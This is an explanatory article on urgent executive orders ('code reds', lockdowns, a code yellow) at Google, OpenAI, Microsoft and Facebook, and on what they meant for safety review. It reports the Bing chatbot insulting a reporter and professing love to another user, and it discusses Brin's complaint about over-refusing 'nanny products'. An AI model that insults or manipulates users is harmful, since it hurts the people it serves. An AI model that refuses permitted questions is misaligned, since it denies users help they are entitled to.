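# "Code red" memos and other urgent executive orders at AI companies: what prompted them and what followed for safety

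## What a code red is and how to read one

A "code red" is an alarm from a company's leaders telling staff to put one goal ahead of all other work at once. The phrase became widely known in the AI industry through two cases, Google's alarm over the chatbot ChatGPT in December 2022 and the alarm at OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, in December 2025. Other companies have sent the same kind of message using a milder colour or a different word. A general name for all of these messages is *urgency directive*.

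These orders matter for AI safety because the companies that issue them also test their own products before release. Staff who drop other work may drop or rush testing too, or they may leave it unchanged. In a few cases, leaders have ordered staff to slow down. Understanding an order requires finding out what the leaders feared and what then happened to the tests. Most of the evidence on both comes from journalists who saw a leaked memo or spoke to someone who had.

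### How an urgent order works

In a typical urgent order, leaders name an alarm level and a single goal, lend people to that goal from other teams, and postpone projects that compete with it. The people in charge then meet daily or several times a week. The alarm ends on a set date or when the company meets a set condition, and the postponed projects are then supposed to resume, which distinguishes an urgency directive from a change of strategy. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, similarly told reporters that the company uses a code red to "marshal resources in one particular area" and to settle what can wait (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025, *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*).

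OpenAI has three levels for product and engineering problems: yellow, orange and red, which is the highest. The Wall Street Journal saw the December 2025 memo that sets them out, and Jacobs summarised the newspaper's account in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*. ChatGPT had already been under a code orange before the code red. Oreskovic (2025), in *Four key questions about OpenAI vs Google*, also puts red at the top of a three-point scale.

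Code red is the top level, but it is less rare than it sounds. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in an interview for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before, and that leaders do so when they want a "focusing effort" on a single subject. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected to declare one "once, maybe twice a year, for a long time" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*). At that frequency, a code red is closer to a management routine than to an emergency. But both men were speaking after the December memo had leaked, when they had good reason to make it sound ordinary.

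Facebook had its own version, called a "lockdown", more than a decade earlier. In 2010, with a rival social network from Google apparently on the way, a source close to Facebook's plans told VentureBeat that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had put the company on lockdown for 60 days. The office opened at weekends while staff reworked Photos, Groups and Events. Zuckerberg declared another lockdown in June 2011, when Google Plus launched. The best account of it is *Zuckerberg Unbound* by García Martínez (2016), who was a Facebook product manager at the time. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg reportedly put Facebook on ‘lockdown’ the day Google+ launched* (2016) called it the company's first and only lockdown. That conflicts with VentureBeat's report and with Zuckerberg's remark to an audience in 2013 that the practice persisted, which theodp (2013) relayed from the news site CNET in *What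 Employee Lock-In Means At Facebook*. Kahn and colleagues count the lockdowns among the precedents for what OpenAI did in 2025.

### Two motives and five questions

Two fears could prompt such an order. *Revenue fear* is worry about income, costs, or the ability to raise money and pay commitments. *Rank fear* is worry about being overtaken by a rival in model quality, users or standing. The 2011 lockdown is a fairly clear example of rank fear. Zuckerberg warned staff that any users Google Plus won would be users Facebook lost, according to the extract from García Martínez's book in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg wanted to destroy Google Plus*. He said this before the new network had had time to do Facebook any harm.

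Few cases are that clear-cut, because lost rank can later become lost revenue. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google's models overtook OpenAI's in raw performance, developers would stop paying OpenAI for access to its models. If Google then gave its Gemini chatbot away, the researcher said, consumers might stop paying for ChatGPT as well. Lost revenue can also lead to lost rank, since a company that cannot raise money cannot buy the computing power for its next model. One can therefore describe almost any order as a response to either fear. It is more useful to ask which loss the leaders had in mind when they wrote the order, and how soon they expected it. Five questions help with that.

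1. What triggered the order? A rival's launch or a rival's growth figures in the weeks before would suggest rank fear. A missed forecast or a difficult funding round would suggest revenue fear. Timing on its own is weak evidence, though, because in this industry some competitor has nearly always just released something.

2. What do its writers name as the threat? Their words at the time deserve more weight than what they tell interviewers afterwards. But leaders write these memos to rouse people, and staff may work a weekend more gladly to beat Google than to rescue a quarter's accounts.

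3. What target do they set? A sum of money or a sales forecast points to revenue fear, and a lead over a named model points to rank fear. *Daily active users*, the number of people who use a product on a given day, is a common growth target that fits either reading, since users bring both standing and income.

4. What do they postpone? People tend to protect what they are most afraid of losing. Leaders who delay research in order to speed up sales are probably worried about money, and leaders who do the reverse are probably worried about their place. Any safety work that the order displaces should show up here too.

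5. Do they give up near-term income? This is the most telling of the five, because the answer costs the company something. Leaders who shelve a product that was about to earn money are not chiefly afraid for the current quarter. They may still be afraid for their income in three years' time, or for what investors will pay for their shares, so a "yes" rules out only the short-term kind of revenue fear.

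An answer of "both" should require separate evidence for each motive, such as one passage about a rival's model and another about a shortfall against plan. A fall in user numbers is a single piece of evidence, even if it can be read as both lost standing and lost sales.

### Google's code yellow of 2019

The questions are easiest to apply to an order whose full text is public. On 5 February 2019 Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive at Google, emailed eight named colleagues and a mailing list to announce a "code yellow for Search revenue starting today". A co-author signed as Shiv. The US government later used the email as evidence in its antitrust case against Google. The Department of Justice's exhibit list for *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* confirms the date and shows that the department posted the document on 2 November 2023. The text appears in a forwarded message, Fisher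 and Dischler's *CONFIDENTIAL*.

It has nearly every part of a later code red. Dischler and Shiv divided the problem into three causes: search queries were growing more slowly than forecast, especially on desktop computers; the year's launches of changes expected to increase advertising revenue were running slightly late; and certain advertisers and sectors were weak. They named people to lead the work on the second and third causes, and asked the Search and Chrome teams to each name one person to analyse the first. A core team would meet every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The alarm would end once Google had hit its forecast for at least a week and was on track with its launch targets.

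The trigger was "steady weakness in the daily numbers", not a rival's product. The order had been under consideration for some days. On 1 February a colleague, Kristen Gil, wrote that the ads team was considering a code yellow to close the gap in search, "given how critical this is to achieving company plan". Her message is part of a longer thread from the first week of February 2019, cited here by its release date as Gomes, Fox and Thakur's *Getting ridiculous* (2023). Dischler and Shiv warned of ending the quarter well behind, and their goal was to meet the forecast. They listed no project to postpone, but they wanted the first quarter's revenue launches out during February. Google also reassigned engineers from Search and from its Chrome browser to find out why queries had slowed, according to Bloomberg's report of the trial, reprinted in The Star as *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred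 line between search, ads* (2023). The order was meant to increase near-term income, not to give it up.

All five answers point to revenue fear, and it would be wrong to conclude that the code yellow was driven by both revenue fear and rank fear. The only separate evidence of rank fear is two remarks about competitors, neither of which is in the order. Darin Fisher, who worked on Chrome, forwarded the order to Ben Gomes, the head of Search, and guessed that Microsoft's Edge browser and the spread of Windows 10 were a significant factor in the missing queries. Gomes wrote the next day that Google should be thinking about DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes on privacy. He was complaining that the push for growth had crowded out attention to the longer-run threat from competitors, so his email is, if anything, evidence that rank fear was not driving the code yellow.

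Query growth could mislead a reader because it can be taken as a measure of either how much people like the product or how much Google has to sell. People who search more presumably like the product more. But Nick Fox, another executive on the thread, explained the ads side's interest in queries by comparing Google to a widget factory, where revenue is price times quantity. The ads team looked after the price and felt that the search team was not doing enough to increase the quantity, meaning the number of queries. User targets at AI companies are ambiguous in the same way, and a reader can resolve the ambiguity by looking for what the leaders meant to do with the extra users.

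The Justice Department's lawyers read the episode the same way. Their *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement* (2024) put the email under the heading "A Call For More Revenue". They were Google's opponents and chose their quotations accordingly, but Dischler's own words support their reading. In another email, from May 2019, he worried about missing Wall Street's expectations again, and he agreed in court that his goal had been "to get creative so that we could try to make our quarter". Google responded about the order's effect but did not address its motive. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company's ads systems do not affect the unpaid results in Search.

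Bloomberg reported that the emergency lasted seven weeks and ended in mid-March. Seven weeks from 5 February would be 26 March, so the end date is uncertain by a week or two.

### What counts as evidence about safety

The motive alone doesn't show what happened to safety, because leaders may leave every test in place even when frightened, or cut corners when calm. Six kinds of evidence can help, some better than others.

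The most direct thing to check is review time. A *safety review* includes the checks a product must pass before release and the people who can delay it. It often involves *red-teaming*, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. A review that took one week when the previous comparable product had four would be worth noting, though a smaller change to a product may need less time. The next thing to check is whether people left safety teams for the urgent project or joined safety teams because of it. A general call for transfers doesn't show whether either happened.

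Overruled objections are stronger evidence of an order's effect. If someone with the authority to delay a release asked for a delay and leaders went ahead anyway, the order (or the mood around it) probably changed a decision. But these accounts usually come from the person who was overruled, so they may be one-sided.

Published documents are easier to check. AI developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards in a *system card* or *model card*, and anyone can see whether it came out with the product, weeks later or never. A late card does not prove that testing was late, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the release when it happens. Incidents after release are stronger evidence of harm from rushing when a longer review would plausibly have caught the fault. Later repairs, such as withdrawing a feature or adding a test, often amount to an admission that the company missed a problem.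 They are also evidence that it was willing to fix the problem, and a fair account should credit that.

The code yellow involved a safeguard of a kind, although it involved no AI model or safety review. Google kept its search engineers apart from the people who sold ads so that advertising income would not shape the search engine. On the second day, Gomes objected that his team was "getting too close to the money". He was willing to help investigate lost queries but not lost revenue. The emergency still lasted for weeks, with Search engineers working on it. When it ended, Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, praised their "heroic" work but complained that queries were still weak. Gomes drafted an angry reply, which he showed to other executives but never sent to Raghavan. He wrote that most of the search team's people had gone into growth projects, and he worried that research was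 not getting enough resources. He added that the team could easily increase queries in ways that hurt users, for instance by turning off spell correction. In court he said they would never have done it. The two men later agreed to replace the raw query count with a measure based on groups of queries.

Of the six kinds of evidence, the record includes staff being moved, an objection that did not stop the work, and a later repair, but no demonstrated harm to users. Few of the AI cases are this well documented, so it would be unreasonable to expect firmer conclusions from them.

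The known memos are also a selected sample of these orders. Dischler asked the recipients not to share his email widely because it held information that investors did not have, and it became public only through an antitrust trial more than four years later. The week Dischler sent it, Shashi Thakur, one of the search executives on the *Getting ridiculous* thread, told colleagues that query-growth figures had been removed from the company's written goals because someone feared a leak. Chen confirmed OpenAI's earlier code reds after a later one had made the news. The sample leans towards orders that alarmed somebody enough to leak them or that a court forced into the open, and it probably misses many dull ones, including any that left testing unchanged. Readers can use the memos to learn how an urgent order came to affect safety work in a particular company, but not to estimate how often that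 happens.

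## Google's alarm over ChatGPT, December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), but had let only a small number of outsiders try it. Within three weeks Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was moving teams onto AI products, and on 21 December the New York Times reported that the company had declared a "code red". The code yellow email of 2019 is public, but no text of an order from December 2022 has been published. The evidence comes from reporters who obtained some internal material, and from what Google's executives later told interviewers and a court.

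### How the Times knew

In their Times report, as reprinted by the San Juan Daily Star, Grant and Metz cite a memo and an audio recording as evidence that Pichai had taken part in a series of meetings to set Google's AI strategy and had "upended the work of numerous groups" to respond to ChatGPT.

Grant and Metz gave no source for their famous statement that ChatGPT's release had led Google's management to declare a "code red", though they may well have taken the phrase from the memo. One unnamed executive described the effort to them as make or break for Google's future.

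Grant and Metz also reported that teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments had been reassigned until Google's conference in May to help develop and release AI prototypes and products. Other employees were to build image generators like OpenAI's DALL-E. These details follow the reference to the memo and recording, so they probably rest on the same material. The reassignment of Trust and Safety, which deals with abuse and harmful content, is the most important detail for safety and the hardest to interpret. Its staff may have stopped checking existing products to build new ones, or they may have moved to checking the new ones, which would have brought those products more scrutiny. The reporters gave no numbers and did not describe the work.

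A second Times report, published on 20 January 2023 and reprinted by the Deccan Herald, drew on a slide presentation and people who knew of Google's plans. According to the report, Google intended to unveil more than 20 products during 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives, had met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut to review the company's AI projects. The slides support the account of a fast and broad response, whatever Google's managers called it.

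They also list Google's priorities for the search demonstration, which included getting facts right, ensuring safety and getting rid of misinformation. Google set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb hate, toxicity, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. The Times gave no earlier standard for comparison, so it is unclear whether the alarm lowered this one. Lily Lin, a Google spokesperson, said the company was still testing its AI internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe".

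### Who declared it

The New York Times gave three different accounts of who declared the code red in just over three months. In December it said "management", and in January it named Pichai. On 31 March, *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (The New York Times, 2023) attributed it to "someone in management" and added that Pichai "swears it wasn't him". Many outlets continued to name Pichai. Almost three years later, the full headline of *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) still credited the 2022 alarm to him.

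Pichai denied issuing a code red in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), an episode of the Times's technology podcast Hard Fork. When co-host Casey Newton asked how life at Google changes once Pichai has declared a code red, Pichai laughed and answered, "I did not issue a code red." He said that he was "definitely asking teams to move with urgency", and that other people had "probably sent emails saying there is a code red".

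Pichai denied using the words "code red" but agreed that he had given the order. Both his account and Grant and Metz's reporting from the memo and recording describe a directive to act urgently. Somebody else in management probably supplied the label. It is accurate to write that Google's management declared a code red, or that Pichai ordered an urgent shift to AI. The evidence does not show that Pichai himself declared a code red, since nobody has produced a message in which he used the phrase.

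The order seems to have affected promotions and bonuses. Newton told listeners that, as he understood it, many employees now needed to meet an AI-related goal to earn either one. He did not give a source.

Pichai has discussed the episode twice since. In October 2025, he told the audience at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later, and that ChatGPT had excited him because he "knew the window had shifted". City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* presented his remarks as confirming the pressure behind the "code red", although none of the remarks it quoted included the phrase. In April 2026, on a podcast with John Collison, he argued that Google had not missed the chatbot wave but had chosen to wait, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like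 Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). Neither account changes the answer to who declared the alarm. Both make it sound like an opportunity, which was easier to say once Google had caught up.

### The founders' meetings

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had left their daily roles in 2019 and had since paid little attention to the search engine. In December 2022 they held several meetings with executives at Pichai's invitation. Two people with knowledge of the meetings told the Times that the founders reviewed the AI product strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to put more chatbot features into search.

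Google's executives attributed Page and Brin's involvement to enthusiasm. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told Kahn (2023) in *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* that the two were computer scientists who were "excited about the possibility". Pichai confirmed on Hard Fork that he had called them and held a few meetings with them, and also spoke of excitement. He added that Brin had been spending time with the engineers.

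The founders may have been both excited and alarmed. But LaMDA had existed since 2021, and they returned to strategy meetings only in the weeks after a rival's launch. They hold a majority of the votes attached to shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, so they could overrule Pichai on anything. He consulted them anyway, which suggests that he thought the decisions were large, but it does not reveal whether he was more worried about Google's standing or its income.

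### The search-advertising dilemma

The obvious response to ChatGPT, answering users' questions directly, threatened Google's own business. Advertising supplied more than 80% of its revenue in 2021, according to Grant and Metz. Search alone brought in over $160 billion in 2022, about 60% of Alphabet's total, according to Kahn. Search advertisers pay when somebody clicks on an ad, and people click less if the page has already answered their question. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who runs a search startup, told Grant and Metz that a user who gets "the perfect answer to each query" will not click on any ads.

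Awadallah's point is too sweeping, because most searches show no ads. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran both search and advertising at Google, testified in the government's antitrust case against the company that about 80% of queries show no ads, roughly 18% show one to three, and a little under 2% show four, the maximum (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Google therefore loses almost no ad clicks when a chatbot helps with history homework, though it could lose many when a chatbot recommends vacuum cleaners. But people who get used to asking a chatbot about history may start asking it about vacuum cleaners too. If the chatbot belongs to a competitor, Google loses the user as well as the click.

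Kevin Roose, Newton's co-host, described Google's position as a case of the *innovator's dilemma*, the business scholar Clayton Christensen's term for when an established company hesitates to adopt a new technology because it could hurt sales of the company's own profitable product. OpenAI had no search advertising to lose, so it could release a chatbot without that concern.

Fear of losing revenue could therefore have pushed Google's leaders in either direction. Worry about that year's advertising would have given them a reason to keep chatbots away from search, while worry about advertising five years later would have given them a reason to build one quickly, before users got used to going elsewhere. Fear of losing rank also favoured building quickly. Since the leaders did order a rush, worry about that year's income cannot have been the deciding factor.

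### Rank fear or revenue fear

The five questions about motive give a less even set of answers here than they did for the code yellow.

A rival's product, ChatGPT, prompted the alarm. The Times reporters mentioned no missed forecast or fall in searches, and ChatGPT had been out for only three weeks and had no internet access. Alphabet did have financial worries that winter. On 20 January it announced about 12,000 job cuts, after hiring heavily during the pandemic and amid concern about a slowing economy. Kahn reported that its shares also fell 12% between ChatGPT's release and New Year's Day. That fall is evidence of investors' fears, and some of it may have come after the alarm.

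Grant and Metz paraphrased the memo and recording as describing a response to ChatGPT, and quoted nothing from either about advertising. The passages about lost ad clicks in their report are their own analysis and the opinions of outsiders, including Awadallah, whose startup was building similar technology and who had an interest in Google looking vulnerable. Google's employees were asking about the company's place in the field. At an all-hands meeting in early December, one of the most popular questions was whether ChatGPT represented a "missed opportunity", given that Google had had LaMDA for a while. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had similar capabilities. CNBC reported the exchange on 13 December, and Newsio (2022) carries a copy.

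Google's target was a set of launches by May rather than a sum of money. The Times reported in January that executives hoped to reassert Google's status as a pioneer of AI, a goal about its rank in the field. The slides included developer tools that might bring in money for Google's cloud business, but these were a small part of a long list.

Nobody has published a list of the projects that Google postponed, so the fourth question has no answer.

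Google risked some near-term income but limited the risk. It kept Bard, the chatbot it released in March 2023, separate from search and put a "Google It" button underneath. It offered AI answers within search only to users who opted in. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, told Kahn in the summer of 2023 that the company was still experimenting with how to place ads around those answers. Leaders who cared only about the next few quarters would not have taken this risk, although it fell short of giving up income.

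The trigger, the employees' question and the executives' goal are all direct evidence that Google feared losing its rank. It very likely feared for its future search income too, but the inside evidence for that is thin: the unnamed executive's make-or-break view and the founders' interest in changing search, with no mention of advertising in either. Outsiders often treated the two fears as one. Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, told CNBC he worried that language models would take market share from Google and disrupt its position as people's "entry point" to the internet, a comment repeated in TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*.

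The feared collapse of search did not come quickly. In September 2025 Amit Mehta, the judge in the antitrust case, wrote that chatbots were not yet close to replacing Google's search engine but "may yet prove to be game changers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). MLex reported from his ruling that no witness at the 2023 trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to general search engines, and that AI Overviews, the summaries Google now places above its results, had raised its US queries by 1.5 to 2%. More queries need not mean more ad clicks, and this evidence does not show what Pichai expected in December 2022, but it suggests that any fear for revenue concerned a loss some years away.

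### Why Google had held LaMDA back

If Google had a chatbot comparable to ChatGPT, its leaders needed to explain why OpenAI had released one first. Google's reason for holding back LaMDA matters for safety because the alarm over ChatGPT ended the delay. ChatGPT's success weakened a safety restraint if Google had been acting out of caution, but there was less restraint to weaken if it had been protecting its advertising business.

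Google's researchers had documented LaMDA's faults well before ChatGPT existed. *LaMDA*, a paper from January 2022, tested models with 2 billion to 137 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It scored their answers on quality, safety and groundedness, meaning whether reliable sources support the model's claims. Larger models gave better answers, but size alone left safety and groundedness far below human performance. Additional training narrowed the gap but did not close it.

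Pichai and Dean gave employees the same kind of reason at the December all-hands, saying that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Verge's *Google won’t launch ChatGPT rival because of ‘reputational risk’* (2022). Dean said that factual accuracy mattered most for products like search, while bias, toxicity and safety mattered most in others. He warned that a chatbot that was unsure of something might just say that elephants lay the largest eggs. Two months later, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told an audience that nobody wants to release a system that "says wrong things or sometimes says toxic things", in remarks that Newsio (2023) copied from CNBC.

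Raghavan repeated the explanation under oath on 26 October 2023. He testified that Google had been testing the technology before ChatGPT came out and had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to put it in front of users. He cited concerns about factuality, because the models got answers wrong more often than Google would tolerate, and toxicity, because they could "go on a rant about something". Google had therefore kept the technology "behind the covers" while continuing to develop it.

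This account suited Google's defence. Raghavan was a defence witness answering questions from Google's own lawyer. Barakat (2023) reported that he also portrayed the company's success as precarious, which helps a company accused of monopoly. The Justice Department needed to show that Google's conduct had harmed consumers, and one way was to prove that Google had deliberately delayed a useful technology. In *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, Alba and Nylen (2023) wrote that both sides accepted that Google had held back. The government argued that it had done so for fear of losing its search monopoly, and that the speed of its later launches proved it could have moved sooner. Google said it had worried about harm to society.

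The Times reported the code red on 21 December, and Microsoft did not add OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine until February. These dates expose a flaw in the chronology of the government's lawyers, who dated the code red to when Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing became public. Their argument is stronger if ChatGPT itself was the trigger.

The *LaMDA* paper and the all-hands answers both came before the trial, so Raghavan did not invent his explanation for it, and it is credible that people at Google were worried about wrong and toxic answers. There may also have been other reasons for the delay. Kahn thought it perhaps as important that a chatbot had no obvious place in an advertising business. In March 2023, Roose asked Pichai how much of the delay had been about safety and how much about the product. Pichai replied, "It's tough to say", and described a mixture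 of factors. By April 2026 he was more definite, citing quality and safety and explaining that LaMDA had not had enough training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer.

"Reputational risk" also covers more than one worry. A company may fear false answers because they hurt users, or because they hurt the brand its advertising depends on. Either motive would have led Google to test LaMDA and hold it back, at least while no competitor had a popular chatbot. The two motives would lead to different decisions once waiting threatened Google's business.

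When that happened, Google launched Bard without solving the problem it had cited as its reason for waiting. Jack Krawczyk, a senior director on the Bard team, told Kahn in 2023 that the model's tendency to invent information was far from fixed. The launch does not clearly support the government's theory either, because Google had not solved its advertising problem by then. ChatGPT's success had made both risks look smaller than the risk of staying out. Google kept some limits, such as withholding AI answers in search on many legal and medical questions. But seven months after Bard's release, Raghavan told the court that Google was "still not completely certain in our responsibility in doing this".

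## Two leaked notes that treated caution as the obstacle

Most of the evidence on Google's alarm over ChatGPT concerns speed: which teams moved, and what they had to build by May. In two later messages, both leaked to the press, executives complained that there was too much caution. Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, sent the first in March 2023. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sent the second to the company's AI researchers in February 2025. Both look more like pep talks from people whose opinions staff had reason to take seriously than like code reds, since reporters described no alarm level, end date or list of postponed projects in either one.

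### Microsoft's worry about Google

Microsoft's hurry had started years earlier. On 12 June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates about OpenAI. The email later became public as an exhibit in the US antitrust case against Google. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI and of Google's AI labs while they competed to build game-playing programs. He took them more seriously once they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. He "got very, very worried" after looking into the gap between Google and Microsoft.

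His main example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Microsoft had the template for it but took about six months to train its own version because its computing infrastructure was inadequate. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, which gave it a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. As a result, Scott wrote, Google Search had jumped 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and Gmail's auto-complete was getting "scarily good". He said Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

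Nadella replied the same day and copied in Amy Hood, the finance chief. He called it a very good email that explained "why I want us to do this". "This" was presumably a deal with OpenAI, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Confino (2024) wrote that the exchange eventually kick-started Microsoft's investment in AI. Nadella's wording suggests that he already wanted the deal and was glad to see the reasons set out.

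Scott feared falling behind, and he backed that fear with measurements. The parts of the document that people outside the case can read contain nothing about caution. Redactions cover two of the four pages completely and much of the other two.

### The pressure to ship OpenAI's models

By the summer of 2022 Nadella had decided that OpenAI's technology was ready, and he pushed every product team at Microsoft to adopt AI, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. That spring, ethicists and other employees had already warned in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking.

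Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022, as Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported the following March. Platformer had obtained audio of a meeting held after the cut, in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that most of its members had been transferred because of pressure from Scott and Nadella. He said the pressure was "very very high" to move OpenAI's newest models "into customers hands at a very high speed".

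One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, because the team's concern had always been the harm Microsoft could do to society. He said he didn't think he would, since "the pressures remain the same". He assured the team that it was not going away and that its work would move into the product groups. On 6 March 2023, the remaining members learned on a call with Montgomery that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

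The recording is unusually strong evidence because in it a manager names pressure from the top as the cause of a staffing change and turns down an objection to the change. Leaked messages normally show what leaders wanted, but not whether it changed anything for the people who check products. By Platformer's chronology, the meeting took place in about October, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Microsoft's leaders were not reacting to ChatGPT's success. The final closure is harder to attribute to the same pressure because it was part of a round of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

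Microsoft disputed that any of this amounted to a retreat. It told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people doing responsible AI work, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the company had aimed to integrate this work directly with products. That is reasonable, since an ethicist who sits with the engineers may hear about a problem sooner. But five current and former employees told the New York Times that Microsoft had not consistently enforced or followed its own rules. Natasha Crampton, who ran the Office of Responsible AI, said hundreds of employees were still working on ethics.

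The two sides also disagreed about Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures using an OpenAI model. In 2022 the ethics team tested the tool and found that a prompt with an artist's name could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing so. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

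### The Bing chatbot

The few people left on the ethics team joined daily meetings with the group racing to add a chatbot to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft launched the chatbot on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview with a waiting list.

Within days, testers were publishing alarming conversations with the chatbot. In one, it called the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien short and ugly and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023). In a two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife. NPR's staff also had strange exchanges with it.

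Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and set the chatbot to end them if a user asked about its feelings. Microsoft said long sessions could confuse the underlying model and lead to a tone the company had not intended. It later raised the limit in stages to 30 turns.

A longer review might well have caught the fault. Microsoft had tested earlier versions of the chatbot, and in November 2022 somebody posted a complaint on its support forum that included a purported hostile conversation. Any tester who kept talking for an hour or two could have found the same problem. But the ethicists' written warnings, as far as reporters have described them, concerned disinformation and critical thinking, not insults or declarations of love. Nobody has shown that a reviewer identified this problem before launch and was overruled. Microsoft could also argue that a limited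 preview is meant to expose such faults, and that it acted on them in under two weeks.

### Schillace's email

Schillace sent his email in March 2023, according to The New York Times, which viewed it and reported on it the next month. He wrote that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at such a time about "things that can be fixed later". He argued that whenever the industry turns to a new kind of technology, the first company with a product "is the long-term winner just because they got started first", and that its lead is sometimes a matter of weeks.

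He wrote the email in March, so it cannot have influenced the decision to launch the Bing chatbot in February. No evidence connects it to the closure of the ethics team, also in March. It does show that one executive still held this view after the chatbot's hostile replies had made the news.

Schillace's phrase "things that can be fixed later" could refer to harmful answers, but it could also refer to missing features or untidy code. The reporters quoted only a few phrases from the email and did not name the recipients. But their article was about ethical guidelines, and it used accounts from 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google, along with internal documents, as evidence that both companies had become more willing to take risks. It is therefore plausible that Schillace was referring to safety problems, though the full email might show otherwise. Crampton responded for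 Microsoft that years of work on AI ethics had allowed the company to "move nimbly and thoughtfully".

Later events undercut the first of Schillace's two premises, because a head start of a few weeks did not decide the race. Google released its chatbot, Bard, about six weeks after Microsoft's. Its Gemini models still briefly overtook all competitors in November 2025, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026).

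The second premise, that some problems can wait, does not apply to every fault. Microsoft could fix the Bing chatbot's hostility by capping conversation length, but it could not have recalled disinformation, one of the harms its ethicists had warned about, once people had read it and passed it on. Much of a safety review's purpose is to decide which faults can safely wait, so the argument does not justify skipping the review.

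### Brin's note to the Gemini researchers

Brin posted his note internally on the evening of 26 February 2025. The New York Times' *Google's Sergey Brin Asks Workers to Spend More Time In the Office* (2025) first reported it, and The Verge's *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'* later published the full text. A Google spokeswoman declined to comment.

Brin's note went to hundreds of employees at Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, rather than to all of Google. Brin had no formal role at the company beyond his board seat, and Demis Hassabis ran the division. Brin recommended coming in at least every weekday, but the note did not change Google's official policy, which required three days a week in the office. Few researchers would treat his recommendation as optional, given the founders' voting control. A source told Cai in 2026 that Brin had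 used the implicit power of a co-founder to direct resources towards work he favoured.

He opened by marking two years of the Gemini programme and warned that competition had "accelerated immensely" and that "the final race to AGI is afoot". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people in every area. He thought Google had what it needed to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He then gave nine short points of advice. The one that made headlines was that working about 60 hours a week is "the sweet spot of productivity". He added that people who work much longer can burn out, and that the few who do the bare minimum demoralise everybody else.

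Brin's note addresses caution only in its last point, under the heading "No punting". He wrote that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" and that "we can't keep building nanny products". He presumably used "punts" to mean replies that dodge the question. He wanted capable products that trust their users. The Verge's reporter took this as a push to remove Gemini's guardrails.

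That may be right, but filters and safety review are different safeguards. A filter blocks or changes answers in the finished product, while a review takes place before release. Brin complained only about filters. He did not ask anyone to test less or release sooner, and his point about speed concerned slow software tools, such as waiting 20 minutes for a small program to run. He also asked staff to make sure their evaluations worked properly. Removing a filter can also be harmless, because refusing innocent questions makes a chatbot less useful but no safer. Brin gave no examples, so it is unclear whether he meant silly refusals or important ones.

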